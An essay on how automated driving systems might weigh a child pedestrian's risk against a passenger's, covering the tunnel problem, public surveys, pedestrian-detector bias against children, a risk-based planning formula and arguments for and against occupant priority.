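# Weighing a child's safety against the occupants' in self-driving vehicles

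## A child in the road and a passenger in the car

A self-driving vehicle can travel on roads without a human driver. Its automated driving system, the hardware and software that replace the driver, chooses its speed and path. Each choice distributes risk among the occupants and the pedestrians, cyclists and drivers around them. The risks are usually tiny, as when a car gives a cyclist another half metre of room and moves half a metre closer to oncoming traffic. In a rare emergency, the same sort of choice can determine who gets hurt. Writers on the subject often discuss one such emergency, in which a child appears in front of the car and the only way to avoid hitting the child endangers the passenger.

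A human driver in that position reacts within a second or so, largely by reflex. The people who build an automated driving system have months to think about it, and Casey (2017) points out in *Amoral Machines* that they cannot leave the matter open. He cites the scholars Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who argue that declining to program any response amounts to knowingly giving up a responsibility to control what the vehicle does.

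### How the system senses, predicts and plans

The system works in a loop that starts with the sensors. On the cars of Waymo, a driverless ride service, lidar units send out millions of laser pulses and time their return to map the street in three dimensions. Cameras pick out traffic lights and signs. Radar measures distance and speed, even in rain, fog and snow. The software also uses a detailed map made in advance, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It combines these inputs into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Cameras and lidar can't see through the bodywork of a van, so a child hidden behind one is missing from the list until part of the child comes into view.

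The system then predicts several possible paths for each road user on the list. A cyclist may ride straight on or swing out around a pothole, and the car has to allow for both. Next, the part of the system called the planner chooses a trajectory, which is a path for the car with a speed at each point. In NVIDIA's driving model *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a trajectory covers about six seconds and consists of 64 points a tenth of a second apart. Control software turns the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking.

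The car follows only the first metre or two of that plan before the loop produces a new one. The NVIDIA team gives 100 milliseconds as the typical time limit for one pass, and its model took 99. It used about 70 of those to write a short explanation of the manoeuvre and fewer than 9 to compute the trajectory. At about ten plans a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres between one plan and the next. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, observes that a rougher estimate of the current situation can be more useful than an accurate estimate of the situation a moment ago. A planner in an emergency therefore acts on rough estimates, because the car keeps moving while it computes.

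The design of the driving system determines where in this loop one person's safety is put ahead of another's. *MoDitector* (2025), a paper on testing driving software, describes systems with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. There, engineers can write a priority between people into the planner as an explicit rule or formula. The same paper describes end-to-end systems, in which a single trained network turns sensor data into driving commands. In these systems the priority, if there is one, comes from training, and nobody can point to a line of code that contains it.

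Waymo's design sits between these. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one learned model that both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectories, which a separate onboard layer verifies. Waymo adds that this layer checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. Neither post explains what happens when every available path risks a collision, which is the case at issue here. The car also has no time for slower reasoning in that case. Waymo uses a slower model to reason about unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire ahead, but finds models of that kind too slow for real-time control.

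### The tunnel problem

Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, called the conflict between child and passenger the "tunnel problem" in *An ethical dilemma* (2014), an article for the robotics website Robohub. In this scenario, you are travelling in an autonomous car along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. Just before the entrance, a child tries to run across the road, trips and blocks the way in. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

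Millar asks how the car should react, but he is more interested in who should decide. He argues that this is an end-of-life decision for the person in the car. In medicine, patients decide for themselves whether to have chemotherapy or resuscitation, and a doctor who imposes an answer acts paternalistically. Millar thinks the tunnel problem has no correct answer for an engineer to find, so an engineer who chooses one for every customer imposes a moral view in much the same way. He accepts that asking users about every possible crash would make the cars impossible to design, so he would have designers seek users' input only where the moral stakes are serious enough.

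The medical analogy is imperfect because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, while the passenger's choice also affects whether the child lives. A reader made this point in a comment on *The Tunnel Problem* (2015), a reply to Millar by the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp. The reader suggested a closer parallel, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it.

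Crisp himself goes after a different premise. Perhaps there is a right answer and we do not know what it is. He then asks what a driver at the wheel of an ordinary car should do under that uncertainty. Some people would call driving on an unjust killing, and others would allow it as a kind of self-defence, but few would say that a driver does wrong by steering into the wall to save the child. A driver who wants to minimise the chance of doing wrong should therefore swerve. Crisp carries this over to driverless cars, other things being equal, though he makes an exception for someone who steps out on purpose to force the car off the road. I̶t̶ 

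is the extension to driverless cars that looks weakest, because a driver who swerves gives up her own life and a programmer gives up somebody else's.

The tunnel problem descends from the trolley problem. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander at a switch, and asked why the bystander may turn the trolley when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to supply organs to five others. Much of the argument since has concerned the difference between killing and letting die. Thomson notes that a trolley driver, unlike a bystander, is responsible for the safety of the passengers and of anyone else the trolley might harm, much like a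 company operating a driverless car. Foot observes that in real life the death of the man on the second track would hardly ever be certain, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on, but Millar's version stipulates that there is no such chance of escape.

Robohub polled its readers on the tunnel problem, and the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank working with Millar, reported the results there in *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014). Of a little over 110 respondents, 64% would have the car go straight on and kill the child, and 36% would have it swerve and kill them instead. The question was easy for 48% of respondents, with roughly equal proportions on each side. Asked who should determine the car's response, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the manufacturer or designer.

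The respondents were 93 men and 20 women who read the robotics website Robohub and chose to take part. Robohub invited readers to the poll in the same article in which Millar argued for letting passengers decide. The results cannot represent the general public, which much larger surveys have covered. The sample was also small, and the 36% who chose to swerve were about 40 people.

The reasons people gave are more useful than the totals. In Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014), the most common reason for going straight on was that the child was at fault for being in the road (32%). Another 20% said a car should always put its passenger first, and 13% feared that fewer people would otherwise buy the cars, leaving everyone less safe. Among those who chose to swerve, 36% gave altruistic reasons, 14% mentioned the years the child had left to live, and 11% thought passengers accept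 a risk when they get in. Those who wanted lawmakers to decide cited impartiality, democratic legitimacy or the need for one set of rules for all cars. Even this handful of readers gave reasons that can't all be measured on a single scale.

### Three things called self-preservation

One respondent wrote, "I bought the car. It should protect me." People often call this self-preservation, but the word covers three different aims, and an argument for one may not support the others.

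The most important aim here is to protect the occupants' lives. Self-preservation here means the priority a vehicle gives to its occupants. Casey recounts how Mercedes-Benz discovered the subject's sensitivity in October 2016, when its executive Christoph von Hugo implied in a magazine interview that the company's future cars would save the people inside even if that meant sacrificing pedestrians. He reasoned that if you can be sure of preventing only one death, you should prevent that one. Within days, the company said that he had been misquoted and that it aimed for the highest possible level of safety for all road users.

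A second aim is to protect the vehicle as property, which is the literal sense of the term. An earlier fictional version is the third of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence. Asimov ranked that law below protecting human beings and obeying them. Damage to a car costs money but does not in itself hurt anyone.

The third aim is to limit the maker's liability, meaning the damages it may have to pay after a crash. Casey expects profit-seeking firms to build cars that minimise liability, whatever moral philosophers recommend. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, count manufacturers' worry about lawsuits among the greatest obstacles to deploying the vehicles, and conclude that the worry is justified. This aim could favour either the passenger or the child, depending on whose injury would cost the maker more in damages.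 It is also distinct from protecting the occupants or the car. An empty taxi returning to its depot has no occupants to protect, but a crash could still lead to a repair bill, and an injured pedestrian could still sue the maker.

### The street scene

In the tunnel problem, the car has two options, each with a certain outcome, and the road has no room for any other maneuver. Ordinary streets are messier, so the example from here on is an invented scene with a few more of their features.

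A car with one passenger drives at 50 km/h along a street with one lane in each direction. An empty van stands parked at the kerb, its rear 7 metres ahead of the car. A child steps out from beyond the van into the car's lane, 12 metres ahead. In the other lane a cyclist is approaching. The car can do one of three things:

- **(A)** brake in its lane, towards the child;
- **(B)** brake and steer into the parked van;
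- **(C)** brake and steer into the cyclist's lane.

B and C are evasive manoeuvres, in which the car steers out of its lane to avoid a collision instead of only braking. The car has very little time for any of the options, and B is the first to become impossible. At a steady 50 km/h, the car would draw level with the van's rear in half a second and reach the child in less than 0.9 seconds, which is enough time for about eight passes of the planning loop.

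The three manoeuvres put different people in danger. Under A, nearly all the danger falls on the child. B moves much of it to the passenger, who is protected by a seat belt and the car's body. The only other damage is to property, because the van is empty. C moves the danger to the cyclist. Child and cyclist are both vulnerable road users, meaning people in traffic without a vehicle body around them, but the child is already in the car's path, while the cyclist is an uninvolved third party who is in danger only if the car changes course.

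The choice depends on four considerations. The first is the estimated risk, which combines the probability of a collision with how badly it would injure a given person. The second is self-preservation, which counts more heavily against B the more priority the occupants get. The third is social values, or what the public would want the car to do. If most people want special care for children, that counts against A. The fourth is the duty not to harm people outside the vehicle, which counts most heavily against C because the car would endanger someone who was safe.

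These can easily conflict. Suppose the estimates gave C the lowest expected injury because the cyclist had a fair chance of getting out of the way. A planner that compared only total expected injury would then steer towards the cyclist, the only person with no part in the emergency. If B came out lowest instead, the respondent who bought the car to protect him would object, even if he was likely to suffer only a bruise and the child was likely to die. The estimates may also be poor. Half a second after the first glimpse, when B is about to become impossible, the planner may still be unsure whether the shape beyond the van is a child.

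## Estimating the risk to each person

To compare braking with either swerve, the planner needs a number for each person under each manoeuvre. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich built an open-source planner that computes such numbers, and Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, sets out the calculation in full. Risk there is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm that the collision would do to a given person:

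$$R = p \times H$$

The collision probability p and the harm H both range from 0 to 1. If the car has a 30% chance of hitting a cyclist and the harm would be 0.2, the cyclist's risk is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The planner calculates p and H for each person at each moment of a two-second candidate trajectory and uses the highest product as that person's risk. It does not add the products, because collisions at 0.9 and 1.0 seconds would be the same accident.

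Before calculating these risks, the system has to detect the child, classify what it has detected and predict where the child will go. A mistake at any of these steps carries through to the final estimate and can't be detected from the estimate alone.

### Detecting a child beside a van

Most tests that compare how well detectors find children and adults use camera images. The detector draws a box around each suspected person and gives each box a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Testers then compare the remaining boxes with boxes people drew by hand. A pedestrian counts as missed if no remaining box matches their hand-drawn box closely enough, and the miss rate is the share of pedestrians missed.

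Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, labelled 20,115 pedestrians as children or adults in street images from four datasets, then ran eight pedestrian detectors on the images. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults, and all eight did worse on children. At night, the averages rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults.

The relative gap between children and adults can be larger in more accurate detectors. The two most accurate ones missed only about 5% of adults but 26% to 27% of children, so they were roughly five times as likely to miss a child. The least accurate missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, which made it about 1.4 times as likely to miss a child.

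Only 591 of the labelled pedestrians were children, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that size is the reason, because the boxes around children are smaller and contain less information, and the pedestrians the detectors missed also tended to have small boxes. If that is right, the averages probably overstate the problem in the street scene, where the child is only 12 metres away and looks five times as tall as the same child at 60 metres. The car also gets new images many times a second, so it can detect a child in a later image after missing them in an earlier one. How much this helps is uncertain, because successive images of a child look much alike, so a detector that misses the child in one may well miss them in the next.

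The van has the opposite effect. Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians who were fully or almost fully visible to the sensors. While the van hides the whole child, the planner has no risk value for the child. The child is then partly hidden for a short time. A child walking at 1.5 metres per second needs 0.2 seconds to move 30 centimetres of body past the edge of the van, and the car travels 2.8 metres in that time.

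Detectors miss pedestrians more often when part of the body is hidden. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including versions of the recent YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians filmed in 31 European cities. Hidden legs raised the miss rate more than a hidden head or upper body did. The most accurate detector missed about 8% of all pedestrians at one confidence threshold, but its miss rate was 9.6 percentage points higher when the right knee was hidden than when it was visible. The detectors also did worse on people seen from the side, which is how a child crossing the road appears to an approaching car's cameras.

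It is harder to establish whether the systems of 2025 and 2026 still miss children more often. The finding goes back at least to *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019). *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, says that standard detectors still have limited performance on children and notes that traditional datasets carry no age labels. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) also treats children as harder to detect than adults, though its subject is surveillance cameras. These remarks summarise earlier research, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not sort their pedestrians by age. Li's numbers are therefore the most direct measurement, but they come from detectors that are now several years old.

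A driverless taxi such as Waymo's also has lidar, which should help. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) reports that lidar-based detectors found more pedestrians than camera-based ones and were less affected by distance. But lidar probably also has difficulty with small bodies. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026), a study of lidar in bad weather, reports that the number of laser points on an object was among the best predictors of whether five detectors found it. A child returns fewer points than an adult at the same distance. Some gap may well remain in a car that combines all its sensors, but none of these tests measured it.

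After detecting something, the system has to classify it as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car or something else. The class affects the system's predictions of how the object will move and how badly a collision would hurt the person. Mistaking the child for a traffic cone would be disastrous. The Munich planner is designed to ignore age, however, so classifying the child as a short adult would make almost no difference to it.

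### From a predicted path to a probability

The Munich planner uses a neural network to predict where each road user will be. The network takes in up to two seconds of past positions, the movements of others nearby and a map of the road. For every tenth of a second ahead it produces an expected position and a bell-shaped distribution around it, which is wide when the prediction is uncertain. The probability of a collision at a given moment is the share of that distribution lying inside the space that the car will occupy:

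$$p \approx \int_{y_1}^{y_2}\int_{x_1}^{x_2} f(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

Here f is the predicted distribution of the other person's position, and the limits are the edges of the car.

A one-dimensional example shows how uncertainty about the child's position affects p. Suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide and the prediction puts the child in the middle of its path, with a standard deviation of 0.55 metres to either side. About 90% of the distribution then lies within the car's width, so p is 0.9. If the car moves 1.6 metres sideways, p drops to 0.1. Doubling the standard deviation lowers p to 0.59 if the car stays in its lane and raises it to 0.25 if the car moves over. The less certain prediction makes braking look safer and swerving look worse, even though the child is in the same place.

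Predictions are likely to be vague when a child has only just appeared, because there is no two-second history and a single sighting gives a position but no speed or direction. The Munich network can make a prediction from the first sighting, but that prediction rests on very little data. Geisslinger's probability also covers only uncertainty about the child's future movement, not the chance that the detected position is wrong or that the car will not follow its planned path exactly.

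Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. They argue that it doesn't account for one road user being less certain of the other's movements, or for one being hurt more in a collision. The second criticism is hard to reconcile with the Munich harm formula, which gives each party to a collision a separate value. The first matters for manoeuvre C, because the car may predict the cyclist's path well while the cyclist has no reason to expect a car to come across the road. Whether the cyclist gets out of the way depends on what the cyclist can foresee. Tolksdorf and colleagues set other road users' uncertainty about the car by hand in their simulations, because models of how people predict the car are still at an early stage.

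### From a collision to an injury

The harm model starts from the change in speed that each party undergoes in the crash. This depends on the speed at which the two parties, A and B, come together:

$$v_{rel} = \sqrt{(v_A - v_B\cos\alpha)^2 + (v_B\sin\alpha)^2}$$

Here v_A and v_B are their speeds and α is the angle between their directions of travel. In a head-on collision v_rel equals the sum of their speeds, and if one of them is stationary it is simply the speed of the other. The change in A's speed is then

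$$\Delta v_A = v_{rel} \times \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

where m is mass. The fraction divides the shock between them, and the lighter party gets most of it. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 30 kg child at 24 km/h, the child's speed changes by almost the full 24 km/h and the car's by about half a kilometre per hour.

A logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from 0 towards 1, then converts the change in speed into harm:

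$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{area}}}$$

The Munich team fitted the constants to American crash reports, once for protected people, such as car occupants, and once for unprotected people, such as pedestrians and cyclists. At the same change in speed, the curve for unprotected people is higher. For protected people, the result also depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. In the raw data, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than one on the other side only because the driver's seat is occupied more often, so the team made the two sides symmetrical.

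H is the probability of an injury graded serious or worse, meaning at least 3 on the six-point Abbreviated Injury Scale. The model uses this probability as a stand-in for severity, so a broken thigh bone and a death both count as "serious or worse". Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) explain in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that they did not want to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They also leave out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and sex, partly because ethics committees advise against using them.

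Injury researchers have published simpler risk curves for pedestrians, based on the car's speed at impact. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, used data from 202 American crashes. Crash databases like theirs overrepresent serious crashes, which makes impacts look more dangerous than they are, so they weighted their cases to match national figures. They found a 10% risk of serious or fatal injury at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h. The height of the bonnet's front edge hardly affected the risk at 24 km/h, but at 56 km/h the risk was 52% for a car of typical height and 91% for a typical pickup truck.

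Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone aged 15 or under, because a bonnet that meets an adult's hip may meet a child's chest or head. Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor, in *Representative Pedestrian Collision Injury Risk Distributions for a Dense-Urban US ODD*, a paper from Waymo, use a curve based on German crashes that also leaves out children under 15. Haus and Gabler (2019), in *Development of an Injury Risk Curve for Child Pedestrians in the U.S*, fitted one for children alone. The published formulas give these probabilities of serious injury:

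| Curve | Pedestrians | At 24 km/h | At 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monfort and Mueller | 16 and over, US crashes | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Campolettano and colleagues | 15 and over, German crashes | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Haus and Gabler | under 15, 138 cm tall, US crashes | 0.13 | 0.70 |

The child curve is the highest, but it is based on 93 children hit in the 1990s, of whom 23 had serious or fatal injuries. Haus and Gabler found no significant difference between a 138 cm tall child and a 30-year-old adult. In *Relating severity of pedestrian injury to impact speed in vehicle-pedestrian crashes*, Davis also found similar patterns for children up to 14 and adults under 60.

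Schubert, Babisch and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a much larger German study, *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*. They analysed crashes from 1999 to 2021, including 2,524 in which the front of a passenger vehicle hit a pedestrian, and found children at higher risk of injury than young adults. Their result deserves more weight because Haus and Gabler had only 93 cases and could easily have missed a moderate difference. The kind of injury also differs with age. *Injuries to Child Pedestrians* reports that the head was the most common site of serious injury in children under 10, while those of 13 and over more often had serious leg injuries. A model that ignores age therefore probably understates the harm to a small child.

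### The three manoeuvres in numbers

The impact speeds in the street scene follow from the distances. Suppose the car starts to brake 0.2 seconds after the child appears and then slows at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, it covers 2.8 metres before the brakes act. That leaves 9.2 metres to the child under manoeuvre A, and the speed at impact is

$$v = \sqrt{13.9^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 9.2} \approx 6.7 \text{ m/s}$$

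or about 24 km/h. Under B the car has only 4.2 metres of braking before the van and hits it at about 40 km/h.

The delay matters a great deal. If the detector misses the child for one more pass of the planning loop, a tenth of a second, the car hits the child at 30 km/h instead of 24. Three missed passes make it 38 km/h, and on Monfort and Mueller's curve the chance of serious injury goes from 0.10 to 0.29. (At a starting speed of 40 km/h, the original 0.2-second delay would let the car stop before reaching the child.)

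The table below gives a risk to each person under each manoeuvre. **The figures are illustrative**, and each product is probability × harm.

| Manoeuvre | Child | Passenger | Cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.091 |
| B: brake and steer into van | 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 | 0 | 0.046 |
| C: brake and steer into cyclist's lane | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 | 0.072 |

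The harm of 0.10 to the child matches the adult curves at 24 km/h and is a little low for a child. The passenger's harm in B is only 0.04 because the passenger has a seat belt and a crumple zone. If the van weighs 2,000 kg, the car's speed changes by about 23 km/h when it hits the van, nearly the same change as the child undergoes in A. The cyclist's harm is twice the child's because the car and the cyclist are moving towards each other and their speeds add up.

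If the risks are added, which is only one way to combine them, B is best, C is second and A is worst. The choice of injury curve does not change the order of A and B. When the child's harm is 0.08, the total is 0.073 for A and 0.044 for B, and the gap is wider at 0.13.

The chance that the car still hits the child in B matters more. The table puts it at 0.1, which assumes that the van stops the car. If it is q instead, the total for B is 0.10q + 0.036, which exceeds A's 0.091 once q is above 0.55. It could easily be that high. The car reaches the van about a third of a second after it begins to react, and in that time it could move less than half a metre sideways, even if the tyres used all their grip for steering. So it might clip the corner of the van and slide on towards the child.

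Limited grip is also a problem for the impact speeds, because tyres braking as hard as they can have almost no grip left for steering. Any substantial swerve would require braking less, so the car would hit the van or the cyclist faster. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that debates about such dilemmas rely on idealised scenarios and exaggerate what the vehicles can do, and that cars should brake by default in a crash instead of swerving. The numbers here give some support to braking by default, since A is the only manoeuvre whose outcome does not depend on a precise swerve.

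C is even more sensitive. It ranks second with a 0.3 chance of hitting the cyclist, but it would have the lowest total of the three below 0.17 and the highest above about 0.4. All of these values are plausible for a cyclist who may brake, swerve or freeze, and the planner has about a second of prediction to distinguish between them.

The total for B also depends on the van being empty, which the car may be unable to detect. Geisslinger points out that the planner has no information about how many people are in another vehicle or where they are sitting. If the van held one person with the same risk as the passenger, 0.036, the total for B would rise to 0.082. That is still below A, but steering into the cyclist's lane would then have the lowest total.

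## Reasons to protect the occupants, and their limits

In the street scene, steering into the van has the lowest total risk, but it raises the passenger's risk from 0.001 to 0.036. People who think the car shouldn't do that for a stranger usually argue that a carrier owes its passengers special care, that saving the people inside the car is more certain, or that nobody will buy a car that might sacrifice them.

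### A carrier's duty

Someone who carries passengers for payment owes them duties that they don't owe strangers. Many American courts, for example, require bus and taxi companies to take more than ordinary care to protect their passengers. This reasoning fits driverless cars well, because the passengers can't steer or brake and depend completely on the company that runs the car.

This duty gives the company good reason to maintain the brakes and fit good airbags, which protect the passenger without shifting danger onto anyone else. To give the passenger priority in a crash, the company would also need permission to injure a stranger for the passenger's sake, which a duty of care doesn't normally include. An ambulance crew owes a great deal to its patient but may not run over a pedestrian to reach the hospital sooner. The company also owes something to the child, since it put the car on the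 street. The argument doesn't cover people who ride in their own cars, because they have no carrier to owe them a duty.

If two paths are equally dangerous for everyone outside the vehicle, the duty still gives the company good reason to choose the one that is safer for its passenger.

Few people in the industry seem to go further. For *All things equal* (2025), Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 experts, 33 of whom had worked directly on developing automated vehicles. In one scenario, a boulder falls onto the road, and the car can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. Self-interested reasoning came up in only a few interviews. One expert would keep the car on the road even if more than one passenger died, because the "pedestrian has nothing to do with it". That answer is easier to give here than in the street scene, because this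 pedestrian is on the pavement, whereas the child is in the road.

### Mercedes-Benz and the surer rescue

Christoph von Hugo, the Mercedes-Benz manager whose remark caused the controversy of October 2016, argued for protecting the occupants because the car could be more certain of saving them. *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016) reports that he told *Car and Driver* at the Paris Motor Show that you could sacrifice the car, but you don't know what happens afterwards to the people you saved by doing so. He concluded, "So you save the ones you know you can save."

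Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed an official correction from von Hugo's employer, Daimler, which denied ever deciding in favour of occupants. Daimler said that German law forbids choosing one person over another, and that neither programmers nor machines have any right to weigh the value of lives. The company also claimed that von Hugo had been misquoted, but *Car and Driver* told Jalopnik that nobody had yet notified it of a misquotation, so what he meant remains unclear.

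Whether or not he meant it, his argument doesn't justify giving the passenger extra weight. Suppose that swerving would certainly kill the passenger and would save the child only 60% of the time, while driving on would kill only the child. Swerving would result in 1.4 expected deaths and driving on in 1, so the car should drive on. A planner that counts both people equally produces the same decision, because its estimate already includes the 60%. Extra weight for the passenger would count the same uncertainty twice.

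In the street scene, too, counting everyone equally already favours braking over hitting the van once the chance that the car still hits the child exceeds 0.55. The passenger will also probably walk away from a collision with the van, so it is odd to describe braking as saving the passenger.

### Whether people would buy the cars

Morris also noted that giving passengers priority would probably attract buyers. This matters morally if automated cars are safer than human drivers, because people who refuse a car that might sacrifice them will go on driving themselves, and more people, including pedestrians, will die as a result.

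Most of the evidence goes back to *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), published in *Science* in 2016. They ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 US residents, whom they recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid 25 cents each. In most of the scenarios, a car had to kill either its passenger or one or more pedestrians.

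In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Their median answer on how cars should behave was 85, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). But approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save. In another survey, the average approval rate was 23% when it would save only one. The street scene also has one person on each side, so the 76% figure is little guide to how people would judge it.

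People were much less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers than to approve of one. When 259 people rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, the median was 50 out of 100 for one that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and a family member riding along. In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points both for morality and for use in other people's cars, but 33 when people were choosing what to buy.

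Among the last 393 participants, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without government regulation, but 21 if the government required the car to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that such a rule might cause more deaths by delaying adoption than it prevented. They also warn that people gave these answers at the very start of a public debate and might change their minds.

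Later surveys have complicated this picture. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China about a car whose brakes fail in front of five pedestrians. Participants said whether they would design a car with each of four rules, and whether they would buy one:

| Rule | Would design | Would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number, even at the owner's expense | 56% | 44% |
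| Minimise the highest risk of death anyone faces | 58% | 56% |
| Always protect the owner | 39% | 42% |
| Hybrid: protect the owner, but save the greater number when only pedestrians are in danger | 84% | 77% |

The gap between approving and buying appears again in the top row. But people were no more willing to buy the car that always protects its owner than the one that might sacrifice the owner. The hybrid result is puzzling because the hybrid treats a conflict between owner and pedestrians exactly as the owner-protecting car does, yet far more people would buy it. Some of that difference may come from the wording, since Sui described the owner-protecting rule as "directly sacrificing pedestrians". The answers are a poor guide to sales if a change of description can move them by 35 points.

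Point of view also matters. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary on the American surveys, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) object that the scenarios put people in the passenger's seat and never in the pedestrian's place, although everyone who buys a car is also a pedestrian. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes an earlier experiment in which most participants favoured sacrificing the passenger even when they took the passenger's perspective. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, were surprised by how many people would sacrifice themselves.

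*Willingness to take responsibility* (2024) provides contrary evidence from scenarios in which a driver can take back the wheel. When the car's planned path would kill them and spare the pedestrians, 88% of participants chose to take over. Even among those whose own intention matched the car's planned path, 77% took over. Participants were responding to videos and written scenarios, and a passenger in the street scene would have no time to take over. But the results suggest that some people who approve of a sacrifice would stop the car from making it.

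All of these dilemmas involve death, and usually the death is certain. Krügel showed 1,807 people in Germany an interactive picture of various traffic situations and asked how the car should divide the risk. Participants accepted some risk to themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the conflict between what people approve of and what they would buy may lessen when the passenger faces a risk rather than certain death. This survey is the closest to the street scene, where the passenger's chance of serious injury is under 4%.

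### The adoption argument as a formula

Even if buyers do prefer cars that protect them, it does not follow that such cars save lives overall. Let K be the total distance people travel by car in a year. Let s₁ be the share of it in automated cars if those cars give occupants priority, and s₀ the share if they count everyone equally. D is the number of deaths avoided per kilometre when an impartial automated car replaces a human driver, and e is the number of extra deaths per kilometre from shifting risk onto people outside. The net number of lives saved by occupant priority is then

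$$L = K\left[(s_1 - s_0)\,D - s_1\,e\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the gain from wider adoption, and the second is the loss from shifting risk outwards.

Whether priority is worth having depends heavily on the adoption gap, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people travel 1,000 billion kilometres and D is 5 deaths per billion kilometres. If priority raises the automated share from 40% to 50%, wider adoption saves 500 lives, and priority is worth having if e is below 1 death per billion kilometres. If priority raises the share only from 49% to 50%, wider adoption saves 50 lives, and e has to be below 0.1.

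D is the easiest quantity to measure, because researchers can compare crash records. They know the adoption gap, s₁ − s₀, only from surveys like those above, in which people talk about cars that most of them have never ridden in. To measure e, researchers would have to run two versions of the same planner on the same roads, and any difference in deaths might take billions of kilometres to appear. K may not stay fixed. A commenter on *The Tunnel Problem* objected that road deaths could rise even if each journey became safer, because driverless cars would lead people to travel more.

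If real dilemmas are extremely rare, as defenders of the argument can say, then e is tiny and giving occupants priority does almost no harm. But an impartial car would then add almost no risk for its owner either, and buyers who refuse it have misjudged the danger. Better information might close the adoption gap without any priority for occupants. Waymo's experience gives this a little support. Its cars had driven over 200 million miles by 2026, although its public accounts of the system do not explain whose safety comes first when every path is dangerous, and passengers may assume that theirs does.

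Finally, L counts all deaths equally, whoever dies. Many of the people saved by wider adoption would be in cars, while the extra deaths would be among people outside them, such as the child. A positive L would be a serious reason to give occupants priority, but the people outside could still object that they were being put at greater risk because others were reluctant to buy self-driving cars.

### What occupants accept when they get in

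The passenger decided to make the journey and benefits from it. Another reader of *The Tunnel Problem* therefore argued that passengers should bear the risk, having accepted some danger to life for the sake of transport. This argument seems right for an adult who chose a fast car over a slow one. It is weaker for someone who needs a car to get to hospital, and it fails for a child in the back seat, who chose nothing. The child who stepped into the road made a choice of sorts, but few people would hold a small child responsible for it.

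Belts, airbags and crumple zones give a different kind of reason to shift risk to the passenger, who can withstand a crash better than the child can. Bonnefon and colleagues raise a similar case, in which a car could avoid a motorcyclist by hitting a wall, and its passenger is more likely to survive a crash than the motorcyclist is. The planner's harm estimates already include this protection, so there is no need to discount the passenger's risk further because of it. The estimates don't include the passenger's choice to travel, so anyone who wants it to count has to add it separately.

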